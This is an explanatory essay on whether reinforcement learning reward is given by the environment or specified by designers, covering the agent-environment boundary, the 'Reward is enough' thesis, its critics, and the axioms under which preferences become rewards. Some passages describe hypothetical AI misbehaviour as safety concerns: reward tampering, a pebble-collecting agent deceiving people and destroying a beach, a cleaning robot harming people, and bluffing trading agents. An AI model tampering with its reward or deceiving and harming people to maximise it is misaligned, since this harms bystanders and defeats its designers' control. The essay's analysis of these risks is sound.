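# Where reward comes from for general agents: given by the environment or specified by designers

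## What is reward in reinforcement learning, and which side of the agent's boundary is it on?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the learner receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. The reward is its only feedback, whereas in supervised learning a teacher supplies the right answer for every example. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play chess and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to refine the language models behind chatbots. In each case, something has to produce the reward. Textbooks draw it as an arrow to the learner from the environment, the world in which the learner acts. Much of the argument about general agents, meaning systems that can take on many kinds of task in many settings, depends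 on how literally one reads that arrow.

### The loop, the return and the value of a state

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), divides the problem into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. Often the agent sees only part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview (Murphy, 2025), gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it, so it has to rely on observations and its memory of earlier ones.

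One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The learning part makes only the high-level decisions, based only on whether the battery is high or low. When the battery is high, the robot can search for cans or stand still and wait for someone to bring one. When it is low, the robot can also go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

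The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is a rule that gives only probabilities. To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole run of rewards, and the usual score is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ is the reward for the next action, and so on. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. If the rewards are 0, 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Working backwards gives the same result, because each return equals the present reward plus γ times the next return. The return is 1 at the last step, 0.9 one step earlier, and 0.81 at the start.

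Discounting keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends, if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours reaching rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy. Value is easy to confuse with reward. In chess, the usual reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so capturing the opponent's queen earns no reward, but it normally raises the value of the position because it makes a win more likely. Values are forecasts of reward, so they can't be defined without it.

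The rule for adding up rewards doesn't come from the environment in any ordinary sense. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines a reinforcement learning problem as an environment with a reward signal, plus an objective for adding up the rewards, which can be a sum over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum, or an average per step. Someone has to choose the objective, and that choice can change what the agent should do even when the environment and rewards stay the same. For example, if an agent can take a reward of 0.5 now or 1 two steps later, a discount factor (γ) of 0.5 makes the later reward worth only 0.25, so it should take the 0.5 now. With γ at 0.99, it should wait for the larger reward.

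### Three parts of a world and one verdict on it

The standard mathematical form of all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action;
- a reward function, the rule that turns states and actions into reward.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters.

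States, actions and transition probabilities describe a world, and the reward function defines success in it. How fast searching drains the can-collecting robot's battery is a physical fact about motors and floors, but the reward of 1 for each can is not. The owner could change only the reward function, rewarding the robot with 1 for each step on which its battery is high. Waiting never drains the battery in Sutton and Barto's model, so the best policy would then be to stand still forever, after one recharge if the battery starts low.

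The sizes of the rewards matter as much as the events they are attached to. Suppose, for illustration, that a search finds two cans on average and that a low battery lasts through the search with probability 0.8. The expected reward for searching on a low battery is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0. Raising the penalty for a rescue from 3 to 30 lowers it to −4.4. The rescue is an event in the office, but whoever set up the task decided how much it counts relative to collecting cans.

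The notation can hide this. Sutton and Barto usually write one function, p(s′, r | s, a), for the joint probability of the next state s′ and the reward r, given the state s and the action a, and they call it the dynamics of the process. Murphy uses separate distributions for states and rewards. The choice makes no mathematical difference here, since summing the joint probabilities over all rewards gives the transition probabilities. But the joint form makes the reward for a can look like the same kind of fact as the drain on a battery. The two are alike to the learner, which has to find out both. In *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a chapter of another textbook, the agent starts out knowing only which states and actions are possible, and it has to discover the dynamics and the reward function by acting.

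### Where the boundary runs

In reinforcement learning, the formal agent is much smaller than a whole robot, animal or person. Sutton and Barto advise counting a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors as part of the environment, along with the muscles, skeleton and sense organs of an animal or person. Silver and colleagues define the agent as only the decision-making entity. They count its body, if it has one, as part of the environment, along with other agents, including people.

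As a general rule, Sutton and Barto's textbook treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent. They grant that reward is presumably computed inside the physical body of the animal or machine, but they still place the computation outside the agent because it "defines the task facing the agent" and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily.

That argument is about what makes something a task. An agent that could set its own reward would choose the largest number available and have no reason to learn anything about cans or chess. The word "arbitrarily" matters because an agent affects its reward all the time, for instance by finding a can, but it can't set the number directly. In Sutton and Barto's account, the boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still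 face a hard problem, just as a person can understand exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it.

So the textbook reason is a condition that the modeller imposes, and a real system may not meet it. The reward computation runs on a computer, often using data from a sensor, and a capable enough agent might interfere with either one. Researchers call this reward tampering. If it happens, the modeller has put the boundary in the wrong place, because the agent can control something the modeller assumed it couldn't.

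Modellers have a lot of freedom in where they draw the boundary between agent and environment. In Sutton and Barto's example of driving, the actions could be presses on the accelerator, the torque of the tyres on the road, the twitches of the driver's muscles, or the choice of where to go, and each option puts the boundary in a different place. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that engineers often treat a pre-processing step as part of the agent in one formulation and as part of the environment in another. The two formulations describe the same problem, but their value functions differ, and a theoretical analysis can give them different performance guarantees.

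Murphy puts reward on both sides of the agent's boundary within a few pages. His opening diagram shows a small agent in a big world, and this agent computes its reward internally by comparing its own state with a goal that it holds. When he introduces the MDP, the environment sends the reward, "as opposed to the agent". The two pictures can describe the same machine, because "agent" in the diagram means the whole system, including its goal and memory, while in the MDP it means only the part that chooses actions. Relabelling the component that holds the goal and scores progress as environment gives the MDP picture without changing the machine. The same relabelling works for intrinsic reward, such as a bonus for novelty that a learning system computes for itself.

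### Two meanings of "from the environment"

The sentence "the reward comes from the environment" can therefore mean two things. The first is that the reward reaches the decision-maker from outside, which is true of every reinforcement learner by definition and so gives no information about the world the learner lives in. The second is that the reward exists in the world regardless of what any builder chose, as gravity does. This second claim could be false of a given agent, or of all artificial ones.

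The formal definition allows reward to come from many kinds of sources. Silver and colleagues give the examples of a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger and a kitchen robot whose reward is a measure of cleanliness, which a footnote says might come from occasional human inspection. They also allow for reward from a user's thumbs-up, clicks or a questionnaire. The squirrel's hunger, a line of code in a training script and a person filling in a form are all on the environment's side of the boundary, though people designed all of these rewards except the squirrel's.

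*Environment-given reward* is reward treated as a fixed part of the problem the agent faces, whoever or whatever produced it. *Designer-specified reward* is reward that exists because someone who builds or deploys the agent chose, wrote or trained the rule for it. A reward can be both, as the can-collecting robot's is. Its reward rule is as fixed as the floor plan during learning, but the rule exists only because somebody decided that cans were good and rescues three times as bad.

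Physical measurements blur the distinction a little. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent sets the temperature and stirring rate of a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria, and the reward is the rate at which the vat produces a useful chemical. That rate is a fact about the vat, whether or not anyone uses it as a reward. But someone judged the chemical useful and chose to base the reward on its production rate rather than, say, its purity or the cost of electricity. The rate, one of many measurable quantities in the vat, became a reward when an engineer connected it to the learner.

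Sutton and Barto write that people who want an agent to do something for them must provide rewards in such a way that the agent achieves their goals by maximising those rewards. Murphy likewise leaves it to the user to define the reward function. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024), a workshop paper from Google DeepMind, treats this dependence on people as an obstacle. According to Mathewson, most research presumes that a meaningful reward is available at every moment in any environment the agent might enter, but in practice the reward most often comes from a function that a human explicitly programmed. Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if someone has to define such a function before an agent can start work in each new environment. These accounts show that the arrow in the diagram cannot settle where reward comes from, because it looks the same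 whether or not a designer specified the reward. They do not prove that an artificial agent's reward must always trace back to a designer.

### What the reward hypothesis claims

The whole framework rests on the reward hypothesis, put forward by Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook: every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. The hypothesis is contested. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) aims to specify the requirements that goals must meet for it to hold, without affirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among three implicit assumptions that the field should shift its emphasis away from. Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not specify who or what sends the number.

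Silver and colleagues warn against confusing Sutton's hypothesis, that goals can be written as rewards, with their own reward-is-enough thesis, that the abilities people call intelligence arise from the pursuit of a reward. One can accept either claim without the other. "Keep the kitchen clean" might translate perfectly into a reward, but a robot that maximised it might still never learn to talk. It might also be that some human purposes are impossible to express as a single number, while a robot rewarded for a clean kitchen does learn language because understanding conversation at the table helps it predict how much mess there will be.

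## What does the reward-is-enough thesis say about the source of reward?

The kitchen robot that learns language in order to predict mess is one of two running examples in *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by four researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Researchers had usually given each ability its own objective, such as matching labelled photographs for perception, parsing for language, or finding the equilibrium of a game for social intelligence. The paper proposed instead that a single objective, maximizing total reward, could account for all of these abilities. It said little about the source of the reward, only that it comes from the environment and that the choice of reward may hardly matter for producing intelligence.

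### From a rich environment to a general agent

The argument has four steps:

1. The natural world is so complicated that an animal or machine needs many abilities to do well in it.
2. Behaviour that earns as much reward as possible in such a world must therefore include those abilities.
3. A learner that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its total reward will eventually acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly requires.
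4. A powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment could therefore become generally intelligent.

To keep its hunger down, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other animals about their location. None of these abilities needs its own reward, because they all help the squirrel avoid hunger. Silver and colleagues think that serving a single reward also explains why an ability exists. For example, an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs because it could be eaten if it confused them.

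The second step is nearly true by definition, since if nothing can earn the top reward without language, whatever earns it has language. The argument therefore depends on the first step, which is about the world, and the third, which is about learning algorithms. Someone could accept that intelligence serves reward in squirrels and still doubt that any learner we can build would acquire it by trial and error. Sutton separated these two claims in a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson (AIhub, *What is AI?*, 2021). Hanson thought the paper should have explained how an agent builds internal models of the world. Sutton replied that it couldn't, because the paper was about the problem, and reward is enough for the problem, "not for the solution".

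Silver and colleagues claim that an agent rewarded for something other than grammar would still learn grammar if language helped it get that reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating might get food only if it can follow complicated directions or bargain. They distinguish this from the much weaker claim that a designer can induce any behaviour by writing a reward for it, such as a point for every grammatical sentence.

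Silver and colleagues also tie general intelligence to a single reward, pursued through the varied demands of one life. Other researchers sometimes define it by performance across a set of environments with different goals. An animal has to forage, fight and flee at different times, all in the service of one reward such as hunger or reproduction. Silver and colleagues expect a machine with a rich enough stream of experience to need just as many subgoals for a reward as simple as battery life.

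### Where the paper locates reward

"Reward is enough" formally defines a reward as "a special scalar observation" (a single number) that a reward signal in the environment emits at every time step. The definition does not specify who or what built the signal.

In every artificial example, the reward can be traced to a person, such as the one who occasionally inspects the robot's kitchen. Silver and colleagues also cite agents that learned from Atari game scores or a robot arm's successful grips, which researchers had chosen as the rewards. Silver and colleagues see an advantage in rewards that come directly from people, such as a thumbs-up, for goals that nobody can define in advance but people recognise when they see them.

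"Reward is Enough" defines the squirrel's reward loosely. The reward is satiation in the main text and food consumption in a figure caption, and the paper adds that survival time, freedom from pain or reproductive success would require similar abilities. These rewards differ, since satiation stops rewarding the squirrel once it is full, while consumption rewards it for as long as it can keep eating. The imprecision does no harm in a theory of squirrels, because the theorist is only trying to describe drives the squirrel already has. Sutton told Hanson that even in our own case "we don't know what our rewards are". An engineer has to be more specific, because the kitchen robot will learn nothing until some particular process sends it a number.

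A second footnote allows an internal reward that differs from the design goal, provided that it serves that goal. For example, someone who wants a clean kitchen might also reward the robot for looking inside unfamiliar cupboards, so that it learns where things belong. Silver and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in nature, where evolution favours reproductive success and an animal learns during its life from some intrinsic reward that promotes it. In the robot's case, the arrangement depends on a person who has a goal and judges which internal reward would serve it. The paper gives no procedure for making that judgement.

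### The pebble collector

Silver and colleagues say the question of which reward signal to use comes up often. They trace the wish to adjust the signal to a belief that only a carefully constructed reward could produce general intelligence. They respond with the example of a seemingly trivial reward, in which an agent receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect many, the agent may need to tell pebbles apart, handle and store them, find pebble beaches, and understand how waves and tides move them. It may also need to use tools and vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent technology for collecting them, persuade people to help, and build a corporation that collects pebbles.

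Silver and colleagues conclude from this that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the nature of the reward, but that can't be true of every reward. If an agent receives 5 at every step whatever it does, all behaviour is equally good, and the agent needs no skill even in a rich environment. Rewards can also be too rare. If an agent wandering at random finds a round pebble once in ten million steps, at one step a second it will wait nearly four months for its first reward. They accept a version of this point, writing that learning from a very long stream of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback.

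How much skill it takes to earn a reward also depends on how rich the environment is. In the textbook's small model, the can-collecting robot needs almost no skill to earn a reward for a high battery level. In a real building, where batteries age and people unplug chargers, the same reward might require much more. So the claim is plausible if limited to the many rewards that skill can keep raising and that arrive often enough to learn from.

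If rewards for pebbles, clean kitchens and cured patients would each produce an agent that can plan, persuade and run a company, then the choice among them has little effect on the agent's abilities but a very large effect on how it uses them. Silver and colleagues do not spell out this implication. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a short essay on AI safety, illustrates it with a program like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. The program gets better and better at winning when it is trained with +1 for winning and −1 for losing, but the same learning algorithm gets better and better at losing if the signs are swapped.

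The pebble collector's reward counts only pebbles, so it gains as much by tricking people into helping as by persuading them honestly, if both work equally well. Silver and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that reward can favour such methods. They say that an environment containing other learning agents may call for bluffing and hiding information, and their examples of purposeful language are a salesperson who tailors words to maximise sales and a politician who tailors them to maximise votes. If the corporation strips a public beach for another thousand pebbles, the undiscounted total rises by a thousand, and the loss of the beach subtracts nothing. A designer could add a penalty for damaged beaches, but would have to think of it beforehand, decide how many pebbles a beach is worth, and do the same for everything else that people would mind losing.

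The paper's answer to "Which reward signal?" addresses the worry that a careless reward would fail to produce intelligence, but not the worry that an agent trained on such a reward would become intelligent. The paper does not claim that the resulting agent would be safe, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) contends that building general intelligence this way would make harmful outcomes much more likely. Slides for a 2025 McGill University course, based on Silver and colleagues, state that under certain circumstances it is surprisingly easy for people to come up with the right reward functions. That may be true once somebody has settled exactly which behaviour is acceptable, but nobody has done so for the pebble collector.

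Patricia Churchland, a philosopher and neuroscientist, praised the paper in TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021), but thought it focused too much on personal gain in social life. Mammals and birds put themselves in great danger to protect their young. She proposed that the reward should cover "me-and-mine", and called this a small modification to the theory. But this change in what the reward covers could determine whether an animal abandons its young or dies for them.

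### AlphaZero and the step from complexity to ability

The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, which received the usual reward of +1 or −1 at the end of each game and none before that. Earlier Go researchers had studied openings, shapes, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own formal method, and had great difficulty combining them. AlphaZero discovered new opening sequences, learned how local battles affect one another across the board, and played safe when it was ahead, although none of these was part of its reward. When researchers applied the same algorithm to chess, it learned about king safety and piece mobility.

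This is good evidence that one simple reward, arriving late, can produce many skills that nobody specified. It is weaker evidence for the full thesis, partly because the rules of Go never change, both players see the whole board, and the program can practise against itself without breaking anything. The reward also matches the designers' goal unusually closely. AlphaZero's designers wanted a program that wins, and the rules define winning exactly, whereas no rule defines a clean kitchen. Silver and colleagues call Go a simple environment and concede that all their examples are far narrower than what animals face. The McGill slides describe most environments in reinforcement learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough".

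Having many skills in one game also falls short of general intelligence. In the 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero, a later DeepMind system, was a general method for training specialists, and that each game needed its own training. Sutton answered that the researchers had never set out to build one agent for all the games, and that nothing in the idea prevents it. He said a person lives in one world, and chess and Atari are just different states in it. But he also said that the field has no good methods for generalising from one state to another, and that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere."

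That admission is a problem for the third step of the argument, because the single stream of experience produces a general agent only if what the agent learns at one fruit tree helps it at the next. Patel offered language models as a counterexample, since they had gone from basic sums to Olympiad mathematics. Sutton was unpersuaded, because nobody knows what such a model had already seen in training. Even if Patel is right about transfer, these models don't clearly support the thesis. They start by imitating a huge amount of human text, and Silver and colleagues had argued in 2021 that learning from human data could not by itself be enough for an intelligence with non-human goals in non-human environments.

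The first step also has problems. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that a robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. If so, it would not need language or social intelligence, although Silver and colleagues wrote that behaviour which maximises cleanliness "must" yield both. Glukhov argues that a designer has to impose constraints from outside to rule out the violent solution, and has to add more as the robot becomes more capable.

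His other counterexample concerns reproductive success, which Silver and colleagues offer as one possible reward behind natural intelligence. The most successful organisms on Earth by biomass are plants, with bacteria a distant second. Biomass is an odd measure of reproductive success, but the point also holds for better measures, since many organisms without brains reproduce extremely well in the same complicated world as the squirrel.

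A fair reply is that a squirrel can't photosynthesise. The body counts as part of the environment, so an oak and a squirrel in the same wood face different problems, and only the squirrel's is hard to solve without a memory. This reply works, but it changes the first step of the argument. An environment now requires an ability only when the agent, with the body and actions it has, can't earn as much reward some other way. A complex environment doesn't guarantee this. A feeble kitchen robot may have no alternative to coaxing children into making less mess, but a stronger one may have several. Greater capability can therefore remove the need for the social skills we would expect from the argument.

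Glukhov also compares AlphaZero to a set of matchboxes that learns Hexapawn, a game with six pawns, by associating each move with its chance of leading to a win. He thinks the two arguably differ only in quantity, and that the matchboxes show no intelligence. This objection is weaker, because Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals and told Hanson that it comes in degrees, so a very large difference in quantity is what he would look for.

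Glukhov's broader complaint is that the thesis applies a narrow principle to too many subjects. He compares it to *Homo economicus*, the model of people as maximisers of wealth, and to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained conduct by rewards and punishments. Both worked within limits but failed as general accounts. For instance, a typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, which *Homo economicus* doesn't explain. One can rescue the theory by counting a sense of calling as part of the reward, but Glukhov replies that it then becomes impossible to identify what the person is maximising. Silver and colleagues had already distinguished their thesis from behaviourism by saying that a reinforcement learning agent can construct and use internal state, but Glukhov denies that behaviourists ever ruled this out. I think his argument about calling and fulfilment succeeds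 only against the thesis as an explanation of people, because an engineer who has written down a robot's reward knows what that reward is.

Samuel Alexander makes a narrower reply, noting that the abilities in the paper do not include designing reinforcement learning agents, which people can do and a general intelligence should also be able to do. Silver and colleagues could try to argue that this ability, too, would arise from maximizing reward, since a pebble-collecting agent that invents technology might benefit from building other learners. That would require an environment in which building them earns more reward than collecting pebbles directly, and none of the paper's examples is one.

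Even if an environment requires an ability, an agent may take too long to learn it. Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience an agent will need. They say the speed of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the agent's built-in biases, and that environments can be constructed in which learning fails. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat told TechTalks that trial and error might be enough given unlimited time, like monkeys at typewriters. He also objected that reinforcement learning begins only after someone has specified the possible actions and the reward, and that specifying them is the real problem of general intelligence.

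### Sutton's later answer

In the 2025 interview, Patel asked Sutton what the reward function of a general, continually learning agent would be. "The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton said. For a chess player it is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. He thought the reward function should also include a component for the agent's increasing understanding of its environment, as a kind of intrinsic motivation. Four years earlier, he had similarly told Hanson that people value coming to understand the world separately from food and drink.

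"Arbitrary" is the robustness claim again, in a stronger word. As a statement about the mathematics it is unobjectionable, because a learning algorithm will accept whatever reward function someone gives it. The extra component is a different kind of statement. It is a recommendation to whoever builds the agent, and it brings choices of its own. Suppose the pebble collector's reward becomes

R = pebbles collected + w × gain in understanding

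Someone has to decide how to measure a gain in understanding and how large to make the weight w. If w is close to 0, the agent behaves much like the original pebble collector, but if w is large, it may neglect pebbles to study the tides. The formula has no term for the people on the beach, whatever the value of w.

Later in the conversation, Patel suggested giving AI systems robust, prosocial values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on, and said that change should be voluntary. He didn't connect this to the reward function. He and Silver give the choice of reward more attention in an essay from the same year, though *We need a field of Reward Function Design* calls their analysis cursory and flawed.

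Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed describes a drone that navigates by echolocation. He wants it to learn from its own flights, without an expert preparing its training data. The goal still comes from Javed, who says "That's what I want" before explaining how the drone would learn it.

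## Does the world contain a reward for a deployed agent, or must someone supply it?

Javed's drone could fly around a building and learn how its motors respond and how echoes return from the walls, but that would not settle whether it should map the building or hover in the lobby. Critics of the standard picture argue that every deployed agent is in this position, because the world contains no reward until someone supplies one. Mathewson thinks researchers have relied on hand-programmed rewards because people also programmed the environments their agents learned in, whereas "we do not program the world."

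### Two opposite rewards in one world

Put together from several critics, the argument runs as follows:

1. A description of how a world changes (its states, actions and transition probabilities) fixes no reward function.
2. Many reward functions fit the same description, and some of them call for opposite behaviour.
3. A reinforcement learner can't learn what to do until it receives rewards from one particular function.
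4. So something besides the description has to select that function. When people build the agent, the selection is their act, even if they make it by default.

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a dock. It can go to a kitchen or to a beach, and once it arrives it stays there. Reward function 1 pays 1 for every step in the kitchen, and reward function 2 pays 1 for every step on the beach. With a discount factor of 0.9, and counting the step on which the robot arrives, a robot that earns 1 at every step has a return of

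1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

| Policy | Return under function 1 (kitchen) | Return under function 2 (beach) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | 10 | 0 |
| Go to the beach | 0 | 10 |

The world is identical in both columns. Even if the robot made each trip a thousand times and learned to predict every outcome perfectly, that knowledge would give it no reason to prefer either place. Infinitely many other reward functions are possible. A reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0.5 on the beach makes the two policies worth 10 and 5. With a reward of −1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, the robot goes to the beach to avoid a return of −10.

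The same holds in more complicated worlds. For any policy that assigns one action to each state, however foolish, a designer can write a reward function that gives 1 when the agent takes the assigned action and 0 when it doesn't. An agent that follows the policy receives 1 at every step, the most it could receive, so the policy is optimal. The construction doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it works however the world changes.

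Designers often choose a reward without noticing. Mathewson's example is Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. In both the original program and Gymnasium, a more recent library of practice environments, the reward is larger the longer the pole stays up. A student who downloads the library and starts training may never look at the reward function, but has still adopted someone else's decision about what counts as good. Leaving every reward at 0 would also be a decision, and training would then favor no movement of the cart over any other.

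The conclusion needs some care because a designer could draw a reward function at random or let other agents propose one. Nobody would then have chosen the particular reward, but the designer would have chosen the procedure. It seems fair to call this the designer's act, just as a person who settles a question by tossing a coin has decided to toss it. But if the procedure is long and unpredictable, the designer's connection to the resulting reward is weaker, and we may learn very little about that reward from knowing who started the procedure.

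### Games have winners, but they don't have rewards

Even in games, someone must supply the reward. The rules of Go determine who has won, but they don't make a win worth +1 to a learner. A parent who wants to lose to a child plays by the same rules as one who wants to win.

Someone had to decide even what counts as a win in Go. Mathewson points out that the final state of a game is not always clear or agreed, and that rule sets differ in a few rare cases. DeepMind trained AlphaGo and its successors with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game. Programmers still had to turn the result into a reward.

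The rules of Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, determine who wins but leave designers free to choose an agent's reward. OpenAI trained its main agents on a weighted sum of several signals from the game. People who knew Dota well chose the signals and weights at the start of the project. In a separate experiment, OpenAI trained an agent only on a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. This agent learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress levelled off somewhat midway through training. The slower training is a practical reason to prefer the weighted sum, but the rules are compatible with either reward.

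Hadi (2026), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, summarised a talk by David Abel, a DeepMind researcher and co-author of the paper *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Abel said that any single number can be accumulated and optimised, and that reward takes on meaning only once it enters an optimisation process. A scoreboard can therefore display scores without those scores being a reward for any learning algorithm.

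### Why generality makes the choice harder

Daniel Dewey's 2014 paper "Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle" states the principle that as agents become more general and autonomous, designing their reward becomes both more important and more difficult. It appeared in the AAAI symposium collection *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*.

The dock robot shows why this is plausible. It can be in only three places, so a designer can write down three numbers and check every consequence by hand. Suppose the designer also cares about twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on or a child is in the room. Each place now has 2²⁰ possible combinations of these facts, or about a million. A short rule can assign a reward to all of them, but nobody will have checked what it implies for most of them. A bad reward is also more dangerous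 in an agent that spends money, gives people instructions and runs unsupervised for weeks than in a robot that can make only two trips, because the agent could do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

This reasoning doesn't prove that the difficulty must always rise, since a more general agent might also be better at working out what its designer meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about the designer's objective, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. But somebody has to build the agent to do this, because being better at inferring a designer's wishes doesn't by itself give the agent any reward for satisfying them.

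In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors object that Silver and colleagues call for the development of artificial general intelligence without suggesting a suitable reward or acknowledging the safety and ethical issues. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They also point out that describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" doesn't help anyone construct a reward that would make a machine behave like one.

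Vamplew and colleagues also give a more ordinary example, an electricity market in which software agents store and trade locally generated energy for homeowners. Each agent mainly aims to keep its household comfortable and its costs low. Bluffing in the bidding might be the best way to do that, but they consider it unacceptable. A perfect model of prices, batteries and sunshine would help an agent predict whether a bluff would work, but it wouldn't tell the agent that bluffing is wrong, so that judgement has to come into the reward from somewhere else.

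Vamplew and colleagues believe a deployed agent's reward can only come from people, because there is "no other available source for ethics and general goals". But they doubt that whoever specifies the reward will get it right at the first attempt, because philosophers disagree about ethics, values differ between cultures and priorities change. The engineers are usually not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for deploying the system. Mathewson has a similar worry about rewards designed by people other than those who live with the resulting behaviour. "The designer" is therefore often an engineer, an employer and a customer, who may want different things.

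Some decisions will also arise only after deployment. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If there is time, they would like the system to defer to a responsible person or shut down safely. More generally, they propose giving an agent several separate rewards and letting people review how it trades them off. This may make mistakes easier to find, but someone still has to choose the objectives and the acceptable trade-offs.

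### Goals that belong to the agent and goals that belong to its designer

The argument assumes that a goal can exist separately from the world in which an agent pursues it. Bowling and colleagues formalize this idea by defining a goal as a preference relation, which ranks any two probability distributions over histories (sequences of observations and actions). They use distributions because chance may affect what happens.

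This definition doesn't refer to the environment. We can rank histories by "more time in the kitchen is better" without knowing the floor plan. The environment determines which histories are possible, and together with the agent's policy it determines how likely each one is. A locked kitchen would prevent the robot from achieving the goal but wouldn't change the goal.

Bowling and colleagues consider two ways for a reward to express a goal. In what they call the subjective case, the reward is part of the agent's own observations, or the agent can compute it from them. In the objective case, an outside observer provides it as an additional number. "Objective" here means that the preferences belong to a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them, not that they are impartial.

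The designer in this second case has a separate stream of observations and may see more than the agent does. Suppose the dock robot's camera shows only which room it is in, while its owner can also see whether a baby is asleep there. She wants the robot in the kitchen only when the baby is somewhere else, so she sends 1 for a step in an empty kitchen and 0 for a step beside the sleeping baby. The robot's observations are the same in both cases, so it couldn't compute this reward from them, however intelligent it was. In the version of the setup that Bowling and colleagues adopt, she would also do the discounting herself. At one step a minute, ten minutes in an empty kitchen would reach the robot as 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the robot would only have to add the numbers up.

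The owner's reward comes from outside the agent, as in the textbook diagram, but it reflects her own preference ranking, which is the critics' point in formal terms. The mathematics also allows the preferences to be the agent's own, but it doesn't specify how a machine would acquire them.

### Which preferences can become a reward

Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking of histories can be turned into a reward function only if the preference relation satisfies five conditions, or axioms. In the list below, A, B and C are distributions over histories.

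- **Completeness:** for any A and B, the holder prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Having no view is not allowed.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is at least as good as B, this remains true when the same chance of getting C instead is added to both.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
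- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same opening step, t, to both A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms come from the economic theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that each history can be given a number u, its utility, that represents how good it is. One could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it changes u. However, that reward might depend on everything that happened before, so an observer with limited memory might be unable to compute it.

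The fifth condition removes this dependence on the past. If a history consists of a step t followed by a further history h, then

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This has the same form as the rule for the return. The reward r now depends only on the latest step, which makes it a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues show that such an r and γ exist if and only if the preference relation satisfies all five conditions. The rewards are then unique except for their scale, so the owner could double them all without changing the goal.

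Reasonable goals can fail these conditions. Suppose the owner wants as many deliveries as possible but will accept an average of at most 0.5 breakages a day. A slow route gives 1 delivery and no breakages a day. A fast route gives 3 deliveries and 1 breakage, so she prefers the slow one. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the robot at home on half of all days, with no deliveries or breakages. The fast route now averages 1.5 deliveries and 0.5 breakages, which is within her limit, while the slow route averages 0.5 deliveries, so she prefers the fast one. This reversal violates independence, because the coin toss added the same chance of staying at home to both options.

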